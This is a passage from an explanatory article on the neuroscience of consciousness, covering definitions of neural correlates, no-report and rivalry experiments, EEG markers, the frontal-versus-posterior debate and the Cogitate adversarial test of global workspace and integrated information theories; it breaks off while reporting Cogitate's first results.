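# Neural correlates of consciousness and the problem of applying them to other species

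## What is a neural correlate of consciousness, and why look for one?

A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of events or mechanisms in a nervous system that together suffice for a particular experience, or for being conscious at all. Neuroscientists have searched for them since about 1990, mostly by recording brain activity in people who can say what they see, hear or feel. They hope to learn which brain processes accompany experience, and eventually to recognise experience in patients and animals that cannot describe it.

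"Consciousness" here means subjective experience. A person who bites into a lemon detects acid, pulls a face and reaches for water. An engineer could probably build a machine that did all three, but the person also tastes something sour. Philosophers say that there is something it is like to taste a lemon. Detecting something does not obviously require experiencing it. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) point out in *Consciousness science* that a Venus flytrap and a phone camera both respond to their surroundings, but that we have little reason to think either experiences anything.

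### Experience, access and the missing instrument

The philosopher Ned Block gave the two sides of the lemon example separate names. In his *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, while access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018), a state can be access-conscious even if the subject does not report it, as long as the subject could.

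Access and phenomenal experience usually go together in ordinary waking life, and philosophers disagree about whether one ever occurs without the other. Someone reading in a kitchen may notice the refrigerator's hum only when it stops. They may have experienced the hum all along, or their brain may have registered it without any experience until the silence drew attention to it. Asking them can't show which happened, because any answer depends on what they can access. Block thinks that experience sometimes occurs without access. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose instead to treat access and phenomenality as two conditions that every conscious state must meet. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, objects that this decides by definition what Block had raised as a question of fact. That objection seems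 right whether or not experience ever occurs without access.

Nobody has an instrument for deciding such cases. The philosopher David Chalmers imagined one, a "consciousness meter", in a 1996 talk published as Chalmers (1998), *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*. A researcher could point the meter at a subject while recording the brain, and note which processes matched which experiences. Without one, researchers need a rule for inferring experience from something they can observe. The usual rule relies on report, a deliberate signal of what the subject experienced. If someone says "I see the table", the researcher concludes that they are conscious of the table. For animals without language, Chalmers suggests a broader rule, that information is conscious when it is directly available to control many kinds of behaviour. Under this rule, a monkey that could use information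 about a red light only to press one bar would not count as conscious of the light.

Chalmers sets out the reasoning behind the search in three steps:

1. Consciousness goes with the global availability of information (an assumption).
2. Global availability goes with neural process N (an experimental result).
3. Therefore consciousness goes with neural process N.

Experiments support only the middle step. They cannot test the assumption, because that would require an independent measure of experience. The assumption is fairly safe for talking adults, since hardly anyone doubts that other people have experiences and can describe them. But it affects the result, because any correlate found this way will be a mechanism of availability, as Chalmers notes. Anyone who agrees with Block that people can experience more than they can access will suspect that the method misses part of experience.

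### A research programme that postponed the hard questions

As early as 1902, an article in *Science* quoted by Cleeremans and colleagues called for consciousness to be treated as a biological problem. *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), by Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, turned that idea into a research programme. Crick and Koch made progress possible largely by leaving some questions out. They declined to define consciousness precisely, because they thought a premature definition would mislead. They also set aside what consciousness is for, self-consciousness, and whether the red one person sees is the same as the red another sees.

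The question left for the laboratory was what distinguishes the brain processes that go with consciousness from others active at the same time. Crick and Koch asked where the relevant neurons are, whether they belong to a particular type, and what is special about their connections and the way they fire. They also tentatively assumed that one or a few basic mechanisms underlie every form of consciousness, so they could begin with the form that was most convenient to study. They chose vision because the visual system is similar in humans and other primates and scientists already knew a good deal about it. This search does not require a view on the mind-body problem, since a materialist who thinks experience is brain activity and a dualist who thinks the two are distinct can look for the same correlation.

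Different areas of the visual cortex handle colour, motion and form, yet people see single objects, so something must bind the scattered activity together. Crick and Koch suggested that the neurons involved fire in rhythm, at roughly 40 to 70 cycles per second. Their best evidence came from the visual cortex of cats, where two neurons about 7 millimetres apart oscillated more closely in step when one long bar moved past than when two separate short bars did. Most of the cats in such experiments were lightly anaesthetised, which makes the results weaker evidence about consciousness, although similar rhythms had also been found in alert cats. According to Cleeremans and colleagues, substantial evidence now counts against any unique link between consciousness and 40-cycle rhythms, but the search for neural correlates continued without the hypothesis.

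Crick and Koch's position on animals still influences the field. They assumed that the higher mammals have some essential features of consciousness, which made experiments on monkeys relevant and implied that language is not required for consciousness. They thought it "not profitable at this stage" to argue about octopuses, fruit flies or nematode worms.

### Chalmers's definition

By the mid-1990s, researchers had proposed many candidates for the neural correlate of consciousness. Chalmers listed twenty in a talk, from rhythms in the cortex to quantum effects inside cells, and compared them to the "particle zoo" of physics. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) proposed a definition that most researchers have since adopted in some form. It says that a neural correlate is a minimal neural system N whose states map onto states of consciousness, where N being in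 a given state is sufficient, under conditions C, for the corresponding conscious state.

*Sufficient* means that whenever N is in the state, the experience occurs. Chalmers deliberately does not require the converse. Two systems in the brain might each be able to produce pain, and either might be active without the other. Both would then count as correlates of pain, although neither would be necessary for it.

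The word *minimal* keeps the definition from being trivial. Without it, the state of the whole brain would count as a correlate of any experience the subject is having, because it is sufficient for that experience. A correlate must therefore contain no smaller part that is sufficient by itself. This requirement is harder to apply if the brain is redundant, because many small groups of cells may carry the same information. Where such groups always vary together, Chalmers suggests counting their union as the correlate.

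The hardest part of the definition to specify is *conditions C*, the range of cases in which the correlation must hold. Chalmers considers it too strict to require the correlation in every possible case. Several researchers have placed correlates of vision in the inferior temporal cortex, an area low on the side of the brain, but hardly any of them would expect that tissue to produce visual experience if it were removed and kept active outside the body. Everyday cases alone are not enough, because in them the retina and every later stage of the visual system track what a person sees. Unusual stimuli can show which stages track experience and which track only the input. In binocular rivalry, for instance, each eye receives a different picture, and the viewer's experience alternates between them while the input stays the same. A system that keeps following the input, whatever the viewer experiences,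 can be ruled out as a correlate. Chalmers therefore includes unusual stimuli in C, along with limited electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain.

Chalmers excludes cases of brain damage from his definition of a correlate. Suppose an injury just beyond a proposed correlate, N, cuts off its effects on the rest of the brain, and the experience disappears while N remains active. N could still have been a correlate in the intact brain, because the injury may have changed the arrangement on which its role depended. Chalmers concludes that lesion studies, long a main source of knowledge about the brain, give only indirect evidence about correlates. If a correlate depends on the architecture of the brain around it, then one that is sufficient for an experience in humans may not be sufficient in a crow or a bee, whose brains have a different architecture.

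The word "correlate" is looser than the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the term unfortunate because an experience also correlates with its usual causes and effects, and with an adequate supply of oxygen.

### Contents, states and background conditions

When a train passenger sees a red signal and then a green one, some neural activity differs between the two colours. This activity is a content correlate, a correlate of experiencing one thing rather than another. Other activity may be the same for both colours but change when the passenger falls into dreamless sleep and stops experiencing anything. That activity is a state correlate, a correlate of being conscious at all. The brain's blood supply is a background condition. The passenger would see neither signal without it, but it doesn't explain the difference between seeing red and seeing green, or between waking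 and sleep.

Crick and Koch wrote that locating consciousness in the brainstem's arousal system is a little like treating the electrical supply as the characteristic part of a television set. Chalmers similarly distinguishes a "core" correlate from a "total" one, which includes everything physically required for the experience. Where to draw this distinction is still disputed, and Cleeremans and colleagues report disagreement over whether the brainstem's arousal systems only enable consciousness or form part of its material basis.

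For content correlates, Chalmers also requires that the neural system represent what the person experiences. For example, cells tuned to vertical lines should be active when the person sees vertical lines. This match lets researchers predict experiences they have not yet tested, which they could not do if brain states were paired with experiences arbitrarily. Most research has therefore focused on content. For an animal whose consciousness is in doubt, however, the question of state comes first. A content correlate found in a waking human shows what distinguishes seeing red from seeing green in someone who is already conscious, but it cannot by itself show that a bee with similar colour-sensitive activity is conscious.

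### Fink's objection and amendment

Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, argues that Chalmers's definition, taken literally, picks out the wrong kind of thing. It identifies the correlate with a system, and a system exists whether or not it is in any particular state. For example, someone who never eats jackfruit might still have a brain system capable of producing its taste. By Chalmers's wording, this person has a neural correlate of tasting jackfruit without ever having the experience. The definition therefore captures the capacity for an experience and not its occurrence, whereas an anaesthetist or a vet castrating a dog needs to know whether the patient feels pain now.

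Fink concedes that this problem is easy to fix by counting the state or event, rather than the system, as the correlate. Chalmers describes correlates this way in parts of his paper. A second objection is harder to answer. If a neural state is sufficient for pain but not necessary, its absence does not prove that pain is absent, because some other state might produce it. Researchers could then use correlates to find evidence of experience but not to rule it out.

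Fink's amended definition, NCC2.0, addresses both problems by distinguishing individual events from types of event. Each neural event need only be minimally sufficient for an individual experience, so different events can produce the same type of experience. But all the neural events that produce a given type of experience, and no others, must share a feature that is necessary, by natural law, for being a correlate of that type. If researchers knew the feature for pain and could establish that an animal's nervous system lacked it, they would have grounds to conclude that the animal was not in pain.

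This is very useful, but it assumes that a common feature exists. Fink accepts that there may be none, or that it may be too complicated for anyone to find. He also advises against looking for it in anatomy if one wants to leave open whether cuttlefish are conscious. He prefers to look at how a nervous system is organised or what it computes.

### Three candidate theories

Several theories of consciousness can be read as proposals about what that common feature is. According to global workspace theory, a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, evaluation and speech. In the neural version of the theory, a signal that passes a threshold sets off a burst of mutual signalling, called ignition, across a network spanning several regions of the cortex.

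According to recurrent processing theory, a perception is conscious when later sensory areas send signals back to earlier ones. This local feedback can be enough even if the subject has no access to the content, but the first forward sweep of signals is never enough, however far into the brain it travels.

Proponents of integrated information theory start from features they find in every experience, such as unity. They identify consciousness with a system's irreducible cause-and-effect structure, and call the amount of this structure phi. On this view, any physical system with the right structure is conscious to some degree.

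Fink uses the last two theories to show why his amendment matters. Under the 2008 version of integrated information theory, certain simple circuits are conscious because their phi is above zero. Under recurrent processing theory, the same circuits are unconscious because signals in them run only forwards. If each theory gave only a sufficient condition for consciousness, both could be right. But if each is meant to identify the feature that all correlates share, at least one must be wrong. An experiment could in principle decide between them, provided that someone could tell from the outside whether such a circuit was conscious. Researchers have seldom compared theories in this way. Cleeremans and colleagues cite a survey of experiments bearing on the main theories in which only 15 per cent challenged a theory and 7 per cent tested more than one, so a long list of supporting results is little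 help in judging which theory is correct.

### What a correlate might be good for

The search has practical appeal whichever theory proves right. In 1990 Crick and Koch observed that doctors had no reliable way to test whether a patient under anaesthesia, paralysed by muscle relaxants, was unconscious. Chalmers expected that correlates might help with such patients and with people in a coma. He thought the evidence would be imperfect but suggestive for infants and animals, whose brains differ more from those that researchers had studied. Cleeremans and colleagues now list fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI among the cases for which they want a test. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) notes that most studies compare conscious with unconscious perception in neurotypical human adults, so the evidence for building such a test is narrow. The hope is that if these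 people's reports can tie a neural process closely enough to experience, the process can serve as the nearest thing to a consciousness meter for creatures that cannot say what they feel.

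## How are correlates found in humans, and what can they be mistaken for?

Most searches for the neural correlate of an experience use the contrastive method. Researchers hold the stimulus as constant as they can, let the experience vary, and look for brain activity that varies with it. Masking is a common way of doing this. A word appears briefly on a screen, and a jumble of shapes, the mask, follows so closely that people often see only the shapes. A typical experiment has four steps:

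1. Researchers show the word and the mask many times while recording the participant's brain activity.
2. After each trial, the participant reports, aloud or by pressing a button, whether the word was visible.
3. Researchers sort the recordings into "seen" and "unseen" trials.
4. They compare the two sets. Any activity that differs between them is a candidate correlate of seeing the word.

The method works only if the two sets of trials differ in little besides the experience. According to the review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, many masking studies did not meet this condition, because researchers made the word visible or invisible by changing when the mask appeared or how long it stayed. Brain activity could then differ because the masks did. Many researchers now use a stimulus so faint that people notice it on only some trials, so they can keep the display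 identical throughout.

Binocular rivalry also keeps the display constant. A participant who looks at a face with one eye and a taco with the other usually sees each for several seconds at a time. The participant presses a button at each change, and researchers compare brain activity during the two percepts. Many experiments add a "replay" condition, in which researchers show both eyes the same picture and switch it themselves. *The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022) explains that comparing rivalry with replay picks out the mechanisms behind spontaneous switches.

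Brain areas differ in how closely their activity follows the percept. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, summarise earlier rivalry experiments in which monkeys released a lever to report what they saw. The reported percept affected 20 per cent of cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and 90 per cent in the inferior temporal cortex, much later in the visual system.

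### Precursors and consequences

Seen and unseen trials differ in more than the experience. In a seen trial, the participant may have been more alert when the word appeared, and afterwards had something to remember and report. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, call these extra processes precursors and consequences, terms they take from a 2012 paper by Aru and colleagues. Precursors come before an experience and may contribute to it, but are not enough to produce it. Consequences follow an experience and draw on it. Because both accompany the experience, they show up when researchers compare seen with unseen trials.

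Attention is a precursor that is especially hard to separate from seeing. In one experiment, participants counted the passes in a basketball video, and half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through it. Attention also varies between trials in a masking experiment. If participants see the word mainly when they pay close attention, the comparison will pick up the brain activity behind attention along with any correlate of seeing.

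Precursors can begin well before the experience. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* describes recordings from individual neurons in patients viewing rivalling images. Neurons in the medial frontal lobe became active about two seconds before perception switched, whichever image the patient was about to perceive. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe that responded to particular images became active about one second before the switch. This lead did not occur when the experimenters changed the images, so slow button presses cannot explain it. A researcher who averaged activity over the seconds around a switch could easily mistake this preparation for a correlate of the new experience.

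Report and working memory are usually treated as consequences of conscious perception. A participant who has seen the word must hold the answer in mind, choose a response and move a finger. Even if participants also press a button on unseen trials, comparing the two kinds of trial may not remove all the activity related to reporting, because deciding that something was there may involve different processes from deciding that nothing was.

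Which processes count as extra depends partly on one's theory. A defender of global workspace theory may regard some activity, for instance in memory or decision-making, as the correlate itself, while others discard it as a consequence of consciousness. Higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if the subject also represents being in it, create a similar problem for introspection. Some psychologists hold that nothing is conscious without attention, which would make attention more than a helpful precursor. Duman and colleagues therefore argue that the search for a minimal correlate is less neutral between theories than it seems.

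### Taking away the report

Researchers have mainly tried to remove the consequences of conscious experience from their experiments, especially report. In a no-report paradigm, participants do not signal what they see, and researchers infer it from other evidence.

One version relies on inattention. Participants perform a task in the centre of a screen while unannounced shapes appear towards the edge. The researchers then mention the shapes but leave the task unchanged, so participants now notice the shapes without having to respond to them. In a final phase, the shapes become part of the task. Activity that begins when people first notice the shapes is a better candidate for a correlate than activity that begins only when the shapes are relevant to the task.

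Researchers can also vary the strength of a stimulus, assuming that people are more likely to see a stronger one. Because the stimulus changes, such results need a companion experiment in which it stays the same and participants report whether they saw it. Grenoble Institute of Neurosciences' *How and when does the brain transform a fleeting image* (2025) reports that the cortex gradually accumulates evidence about an image even when participants have no response to make. This accumulation cannot be a by-product of responding, but it could still be a precursor to seeing the image, since gathering evidence about an image may not be the same as seeing it.

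In rivalry experiments, the usual substitute for report is a sign from the eyes. *Perceptual Rivalry* established one such sign, pupil size. Ten observers viewed a red and a green grating, one brighter than the other, and pressed buttons to show which they saw. Their pupils were smaller while they saw the brighter grating, although the light reaching their eyes stayed the same.

Frässle and colleagues (2014) used signs of this kind to find out how much of the frontal activity in rivalry experiments comes from reporting. They showed each participant a grating drifting left in one eye and another drifting right in the other. Human eyes reflexively follow a moving pattern and then jump back, as they do when someone watches fence posts pass a train window. In rivalry, the eyes follow the pattern that the person currently sees. The researchers first checked that these eye movements matched button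 presses. They then scanned participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Participants viewed both rivalry and replay, sometimes reporting the switches and sometimes only watching.

When participants reported what they saw, rivalry produced more frontal activity than replay did. That extra activity almost disappeared when they only watched, according to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*. Frässle and colleagues concluded that it reflected reporting or introspection rather than causing perception to switch.

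In the experiment, participants see moving gratings in both rivalry and replay, so subtracting one from the other removes activity common to both, which may include the activity that goes with seeing a grating. The remaining activity concerns the cause of spontaneous switches and does not show that the frontal lobes have no part in conscious perception. Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, responded to the study by warning that researchers trying to strip away prerequisites and consequences must not discard evidence about perception itself. Naber and Brascamp (2015), in a commentary also titled *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?*, replied that the debate needs more careful distinctions and described the result as one about the frontal correlates of perceptual switches.

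A scanner can also miss a signal that is brief or comes from a small group of neurons. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* notes that electrodes in monkeys have detected prefrontal activity in no-report experiments where fMRI and scalp recordings did not readily show it. This is one reason the dispute over the front and back of the cortex has lasted.

Removing the button press may also change what participants think about. Block (2019) objects that people can go on reflecting on what they see even when nobody asks them to report it, so some consequences of seeing it remain. Duman and colleagues worry instead that people with nothing to do will start daydreaming, in which case reduced brain activity might be a sign of boredom. Neither problem is easy to rule out, because asking participants what they were thinking would reintroduce reporting.

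Duman and colleagues also found flaws in particular comparisons. In one experiment, Wilke and colleagues made a red disk vanish from monkeys' perception by suddenly adding moving dots to the display. When the disk vanished, rhythms of 9 to 30 cycles per second weakened in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, but only when the monkeys reported what they saw. Other researchers took this as an example of how reporting can mislead researchers. However, the reporting monkeys saw ambiguous displays, in which the disk vanished about half the time, while the monkeys that only watched saw displays with a predictable outcome. The difference may have come from the ambiguity rather than the reporting.

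### Cells that carry both images

Hesse and Tsao doubted that reflexes were good enough signs of perception. The pupil, for example, also responds to surprise and arousal. They designed a task in which subjects followed a small jumping spot with their eyes. During rivalry, each eye's image contained a spot in a different position. A subject who sees only the face will normally see only the spot on the face and look at it, so gaze direction indicates the percept. Six people did this while also pressing buttons to report what they saw, and their gaze matched their reports on an average of 93 per cent of trials (86 to 98 per cent across individuals).

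Two macaques that had never been trained to report what they saw then learned the task within a day or two. Hesse and Tsao recorded from two areas of the inferior temporal cortex that specialise in faces, using cells that responded differently to a face and an object when only one was shown. During rivalry, 57 per cent of the 348 cells in the first area followed the percept inferred from the monkey's gaze, as did 73 per cent of the 210 cells in the second area, which receives signals from the first. When the researchers swapped the colours of the images and the eyes that received them, most cells kept following the face or the object, so those cells were not simply responding to a colour or to one eye.

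These results are good evidence that face cells can follow a percept without any report, but the cells did not follow it perfectly. Using the activity of many cells on a single trial, a statistical classifier identified the percept with 78 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 95 per cent when the researchers physically switched the images. Hesse and Tsao could also decode the suppressed image, which the monkey apparently did not see, from the same cells. They concluded that the inferior temporal cortex contains a true neural correlate of consciousness, in the pattern of activity across the population rather than in a special set of "consciousness cells".

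### Two images in alternation

A preprint that Hesse, Tsao and colleagues released in October 2026 suggests how one population of cells might carry both images. *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality* (Starr, 2026) describes the experiment. Two macaques wore glasses with one red and one cyan lens, so the researchers could show each eye a different face. They showed one eye a face, kept it on screen, and then suddenly showed the other eye a second face. People then see the new face and lose sight of the old one, an effect called flash suppression. The monkeys could not report what they saw, so the researchers tested people with the same displays and confirmed that the second face dominated.

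The researchers had identified the pattern of neural activity that went with each face by showing the faces one at a time. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) reports that when the faces were shown together, populations of neurons in both the inferior temporal and the prefrontal cortex switched between the two patterns roughly every 60 milliseconds, while perception stayed steady.

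According to the Chinese news report *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知* (侯, 2026), earlier studies had found only faint traces of unseen images in monkeys' brains, but in this study the two signals were about equally strong. In the same report, the neuroscientist Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos suggests that nobody had noticed the switching because older equipment recorded one neuron at a time. Researchers therefore had to average over many trials and neurons, which would have blurred changes this fast. If the same switching occurred in the 2020 experiment, each of the monkeys' 800-millisecond trials would have contained about a dozen switches. A cell would then have seemed to carry both images at once when its spikes were counted over a whole trial.

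The finding is a problem for treating activity that tracks an image as a mark of awareness of it. The pattern for the first face keeps returning, at about full strength, while the monkey apparently sees only the second face. A researcher who found that pattern at a single moment and concluded that the monkey saw the first face could therefore be wrong. On Chalmers's definition, a correlate must be sufficient for the experience. If the monkeys saw what people see, the pattern for a face in these areas is not sufficient for seeing that face.

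Something else must therefore distinguish the seen face from the suppressed one. One clue is that neurons responded more sharply to the seen face's features during its turns than to the suppressed face's features during its turns. A correlate might then be a more finely tuned version of the pattern, or it might depend on what other parts of the brain do with the signal. The experiment does not show which possibility is right, and the researchers recorded from only a few areas. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni praised the work but said it leaves open why the brain becomes conscious of one image and not the other. Tsao regards it as a step towards identifying the neural correlates of consciousness, and it at least gives researchers two strong signals to compare, only one of which seems to accompany experience.

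### The barometer objection

No-report experiments were designed to deal with consequences, and they may be much less help with precursors. Crump and Birch credit this objection to a 2018 paper by Phillips and explain it with the example of a barometer. A faster fall in the reading predicts a more intense storm, but the fall is not the storm itself. Eye movements and pupil size might similarly reflect early visual processing that usually leads to experience. A global workspace theorist could accept that these signs predict what a person will see and still hold that the person doesn't see it until the brain broadcasts it. Assuming that the experience comes before the broadcast would mean assuming that the theory is false.

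Defenders of the method regard report as "a ladder we kick away", in Crump and Birch's phrase. Researchers need it to establish that a sign is reliable, and can then use the sign alone. In rivalry, the input stays the same while the percept changes, so a sign that agrees with people's reports on 93 per cent of trials is not just following the input. Defenders can also point out that experiments with report have precursors too, so going back to button presses would restore the consequences without removing the precursors.

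This is a good reason to keep using no-report experiments, but it does not answer the objection. A process that always leads to an experience will match reports about as well as the experience does, however carefully researchers check. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which the process occurs without the experience. Hesse and Tsao mention such a case for the reflex that Frässle and colleagues used. Monkeys' eyes still follow moving patterns under low doses of the anaesthetic ketamine, when conscious perception is diminished. The rapid alternation between seen and unseen faces may provide another case, this one in neural activity. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* notes that researchers have done less to separate correlates from their precursors than from their consequences.

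## What has the search found in the human cortex?

Researchers have proposed two kinds of correlate in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Some are electrical signals that appear when a person sees something, and others are regions whose activity might be the correlate. The two are linked, since an early signal over the back of the head fits recurrent processing theory, while a later one that spreads to the front fits global workspace theory.

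### Three electrical markers

Gamma activity, the rhythmic firing on which Crick and Koch built their hypothesis, was the first marker to attract wide interest. Recordings from people seemed to support the hypothesis, because distant parts of the cortex tended to oscillate in step when a person consciously saw something. But this synchrony isn't sufficient for consciousness, since it can persist or even grow under anaesthesia, during seizures and in early non-REM sleep, when people often report no experience.

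Gamma activity does not seem to be necessary for consciousness either. Electrodes on the surface of the human visual cortex picked up a clear gamma rhythm when people looked at striped gratings, but no reliable one when they looked at natural images, even though they saw and recognised those images easily. Attention may partly explain why gamma activity looked promising at first. When researchers varied attention and visibility separately, synchrony in the upper gamma range varied with attention whether or not people saw the stimulus, although synchrony in the middle of the range still varied with visibility.

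The other two markers come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. The response to a single picture is too small to make out, so researchers align many trials to the moment the picture appeared and average them. The average shows a series of peaks and troughs, each with a typical time and place on the head.

One of these, the P3b, is a positive wave over frontal and parietal areas that begins more than 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. In masking experiments, it is large when people report seeing the stimulus and small or absent when they do not. Proponents of global workspace theory interpreted it as the electrical trace of ignition, the burst of signalling their theory requires.

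Later experiments found that people can plainly see a stimulus irrelevant to their task without producing a P3b, and that a person's own name can alter the wave even when the person is unaware of it. The P3b is also a poor marker of consciousness in the clinic. Most patients with brain damage who are clearly conscious lack it, yet one analysis found a similar wave in 40 per cent of a group of comatose, sedated patients.

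*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* describes an experiment in which the P3b followed a prompt to report. Participants played a video game while stimuli appeared that they sometimes failed to notice, and on a third of trials the researchers prompted them to report. The P3b came 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after the stimulus, but only 300 to 500 milliseconds after the prompt. The researchers then trained a classifier on the reported trials and used it to sort the other trials into seen and unseen. They found no P3b in those other trials. Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that numerous no-report studies have had the same result. The P3b seems to reflect answering a question about what one saw. Some workspace theorists have accepted that awareness does not always require it, and now look for a different sign in the same period, a point at which brain activity splits sharply into two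 courses.

The awareness negativity is the strongest of the three candidates. Researchers obtain it by subtracting the average response on unseen trials from the average on seen trials. The difference is a negative deflection over the back of the head that starts 100 to 200 milliseconds after the stimulus and usually peaks at about 200 to 250. In *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness*, Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo reviewed 53 studies of vision published since 2020. Of these, 49 reported the negativity, three found no such difference and one was inconclusive. In *Perceptual awareness negativity*, Dembski, Koch and Pitts make a similar case for hearing and touch, where the wave appears over different areas.

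In most of the experiments that tested this, the negativity did not depend on whether the stimulus mattered to the task. In one experiment that Filimonov and colleagues describe, it also lasted as long as the stimulus did, up to a second. A signal that marked only the start of an experience would not be expected to last that long, although other waves may have overlapped with the negativity.

Attention is the main reason for doubt. Doradzińska and Bola found in 2024 that the negativity had two parts. The earlier part, at 140 to 200 milliseconds, was absent when the stimulus was irrelevant to what participants were attending to, and attention changed the size of the later part. Several waves related to attention, and one related to faces, occur in the same period over the same part of the head, so researchers disagree about which wave they are measuring. The tally of 49 in 53 does not settle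 this, because only seven of the studies used a no-report design, and a wave that regularly precedes seeing would produce the same tally as one that accompanies it.

### Front or back?

Early brain-imaging studies linked consciousness to a network joining the frontal and parietal lobes. The network was more active when people saw a word than when a mask hid it, and less active in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no purposeful behaviour. These findings also fitted global workspace theory, whose proponents give a leading role to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes behind the forehead.

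Koch, Melanie Boly and Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory, are among those who place the correlates further back, in a "hot zone" where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. One of their arguments is that much of the frontal activity in rivalry disappears in no-report experiments, when participants only watch. Another comes from sleep studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from the same stage of sleep and asked whether they had been experiencing anything. Comparing brain activity before the two answers avoids the problem that waking and sleeping brains differ in many ways besides consciousness, and participants do no task during the recording. Activity in the posterior zone distinguished dreaming from no experience, and fast activity there matched what people had dreamt of, such as faces or speech. Thought-like experiences, however, were associated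 with activity in a frontal region.

Evidence from surgery is harder to explain away as an effect of reporting. Patients have lost large parts of both frontal lobes and remained conscious. One young woman with extensive damage to both sides of her prefrontal cortex did very badly on tests of frontal function, but her perception was intact. Surgeons also find it easier to produce specific experiences, such as seeing a face, by electrically stimulating posterior sites in the cortex than frontal ones.

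These cases are strong evidence against the view that a person needs an intact prefrontal cortex to be conscious at all. They are weaker evidence about whether the prefrontal cortex contributes to particular experiences in an undamaged brain. Chalmers's caution about lesion studies applies here too, and surviving frontal tissue may take over some functions of the lost tissue.

Defenders of the prefrontal cortex have replied to the argument from reporting. The philosophers Matthias Michel and Jorge Morales argued in 2020 that the need to report does not satisfactorily explain why prefrontal activity differs between conscious and unconscious trials. Recordings from monkeys support their view, because in a rivalry experiment that required no report, the activity of neurons in the lower outer part of the prefrontal cortex changed with the percept.

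The neuroscientist Biyu He gives further evidence in *Towards A Pluralistic Neurobiological Understanding of Consciousness*. In one fMRI study, researchers showed people ambiguous figures, which switch between two appearances, and altered versions that have only one. The researchers could tell what people saw from activity in early visual cortex in both cases, but from activity in two prefrontal areas only when the figure was ambiguous. In monkeys, switching off one of those prefrontal areas impaired recognition of difficult images in particular. Damage to the other, the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes, can cause complex visual hallucinations in people.

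This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex affects what a person sees when the input is hard to interpret. It may supply a guess that the visual areas then use, which would make its activity a precursor of the experience. Smell is a clearer case. The pathway from the nose reaches the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe, without first passing through the thalamus, which relays the other senses. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can make a person smell something, and damaging it can abolish conscious smell. Biyu He concludes that the posterior cortex cannot be the only source of conscious content, and that the dispute reflects the field's preoccupation with vision.

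### The Cogitate experiment

Supporters of each theory could cite experiments in its favor, usually ones they had designed themselves. In 2018, according to The New York Times (2025), a group including Melloni began planning an "adversarial collaboration", in which rival theorists agree on a test and neutral researchers carry it out. The rivals were proponents of global workspace theory, led by Stanislas Dehaene, and proponents of integrated information theory, led by Tononi. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the predictions. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

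The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, recruited 256 people and used three recording methods to offset the weaknesses of each. It scanned 120 volunteers with fMRI, which locates brain activity well but is slow. Another 102 underwent magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains, which give good timing and location but only where the electrodes are. For fMRI and MEG, the researchers tuned their analyses on a third of the usable data and ran the tests on the other two thirds.

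Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants watched for two particular targets. When these were a face and an object, for example, letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant to the task. A picture's direction and duration never mattered to the task. Every picture was easy to see, so the experiment was not contrastive. The consortium wanted to know whether the brain activity that each theory requires was present during experiences that participants undoubtedly had.

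The two camps committed themselves to different answers on three questions:

| Question | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the cortex carry information about what the person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must carry it, as well as other areas | Chiefly the posterior cortex; adding prefrontal data should not improve the reading |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | A brief prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and another when it vanishes, with the content held silently in between | Posterior activity that lasts as long as the experience |
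| Which areas become linked? | Areas specialised for faces or objects with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The same specialised areas with early visual cortex, throughout the experience |

For the first question, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object. With data from implanted electrodes, the classifier was right more than 95 per cent of the time using posterior sites and about 70 per cent using prefrontal ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It worked even when they trained it on trials where the pictures were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials where they mattered, so the task alone cannot explain the prefrontal result.

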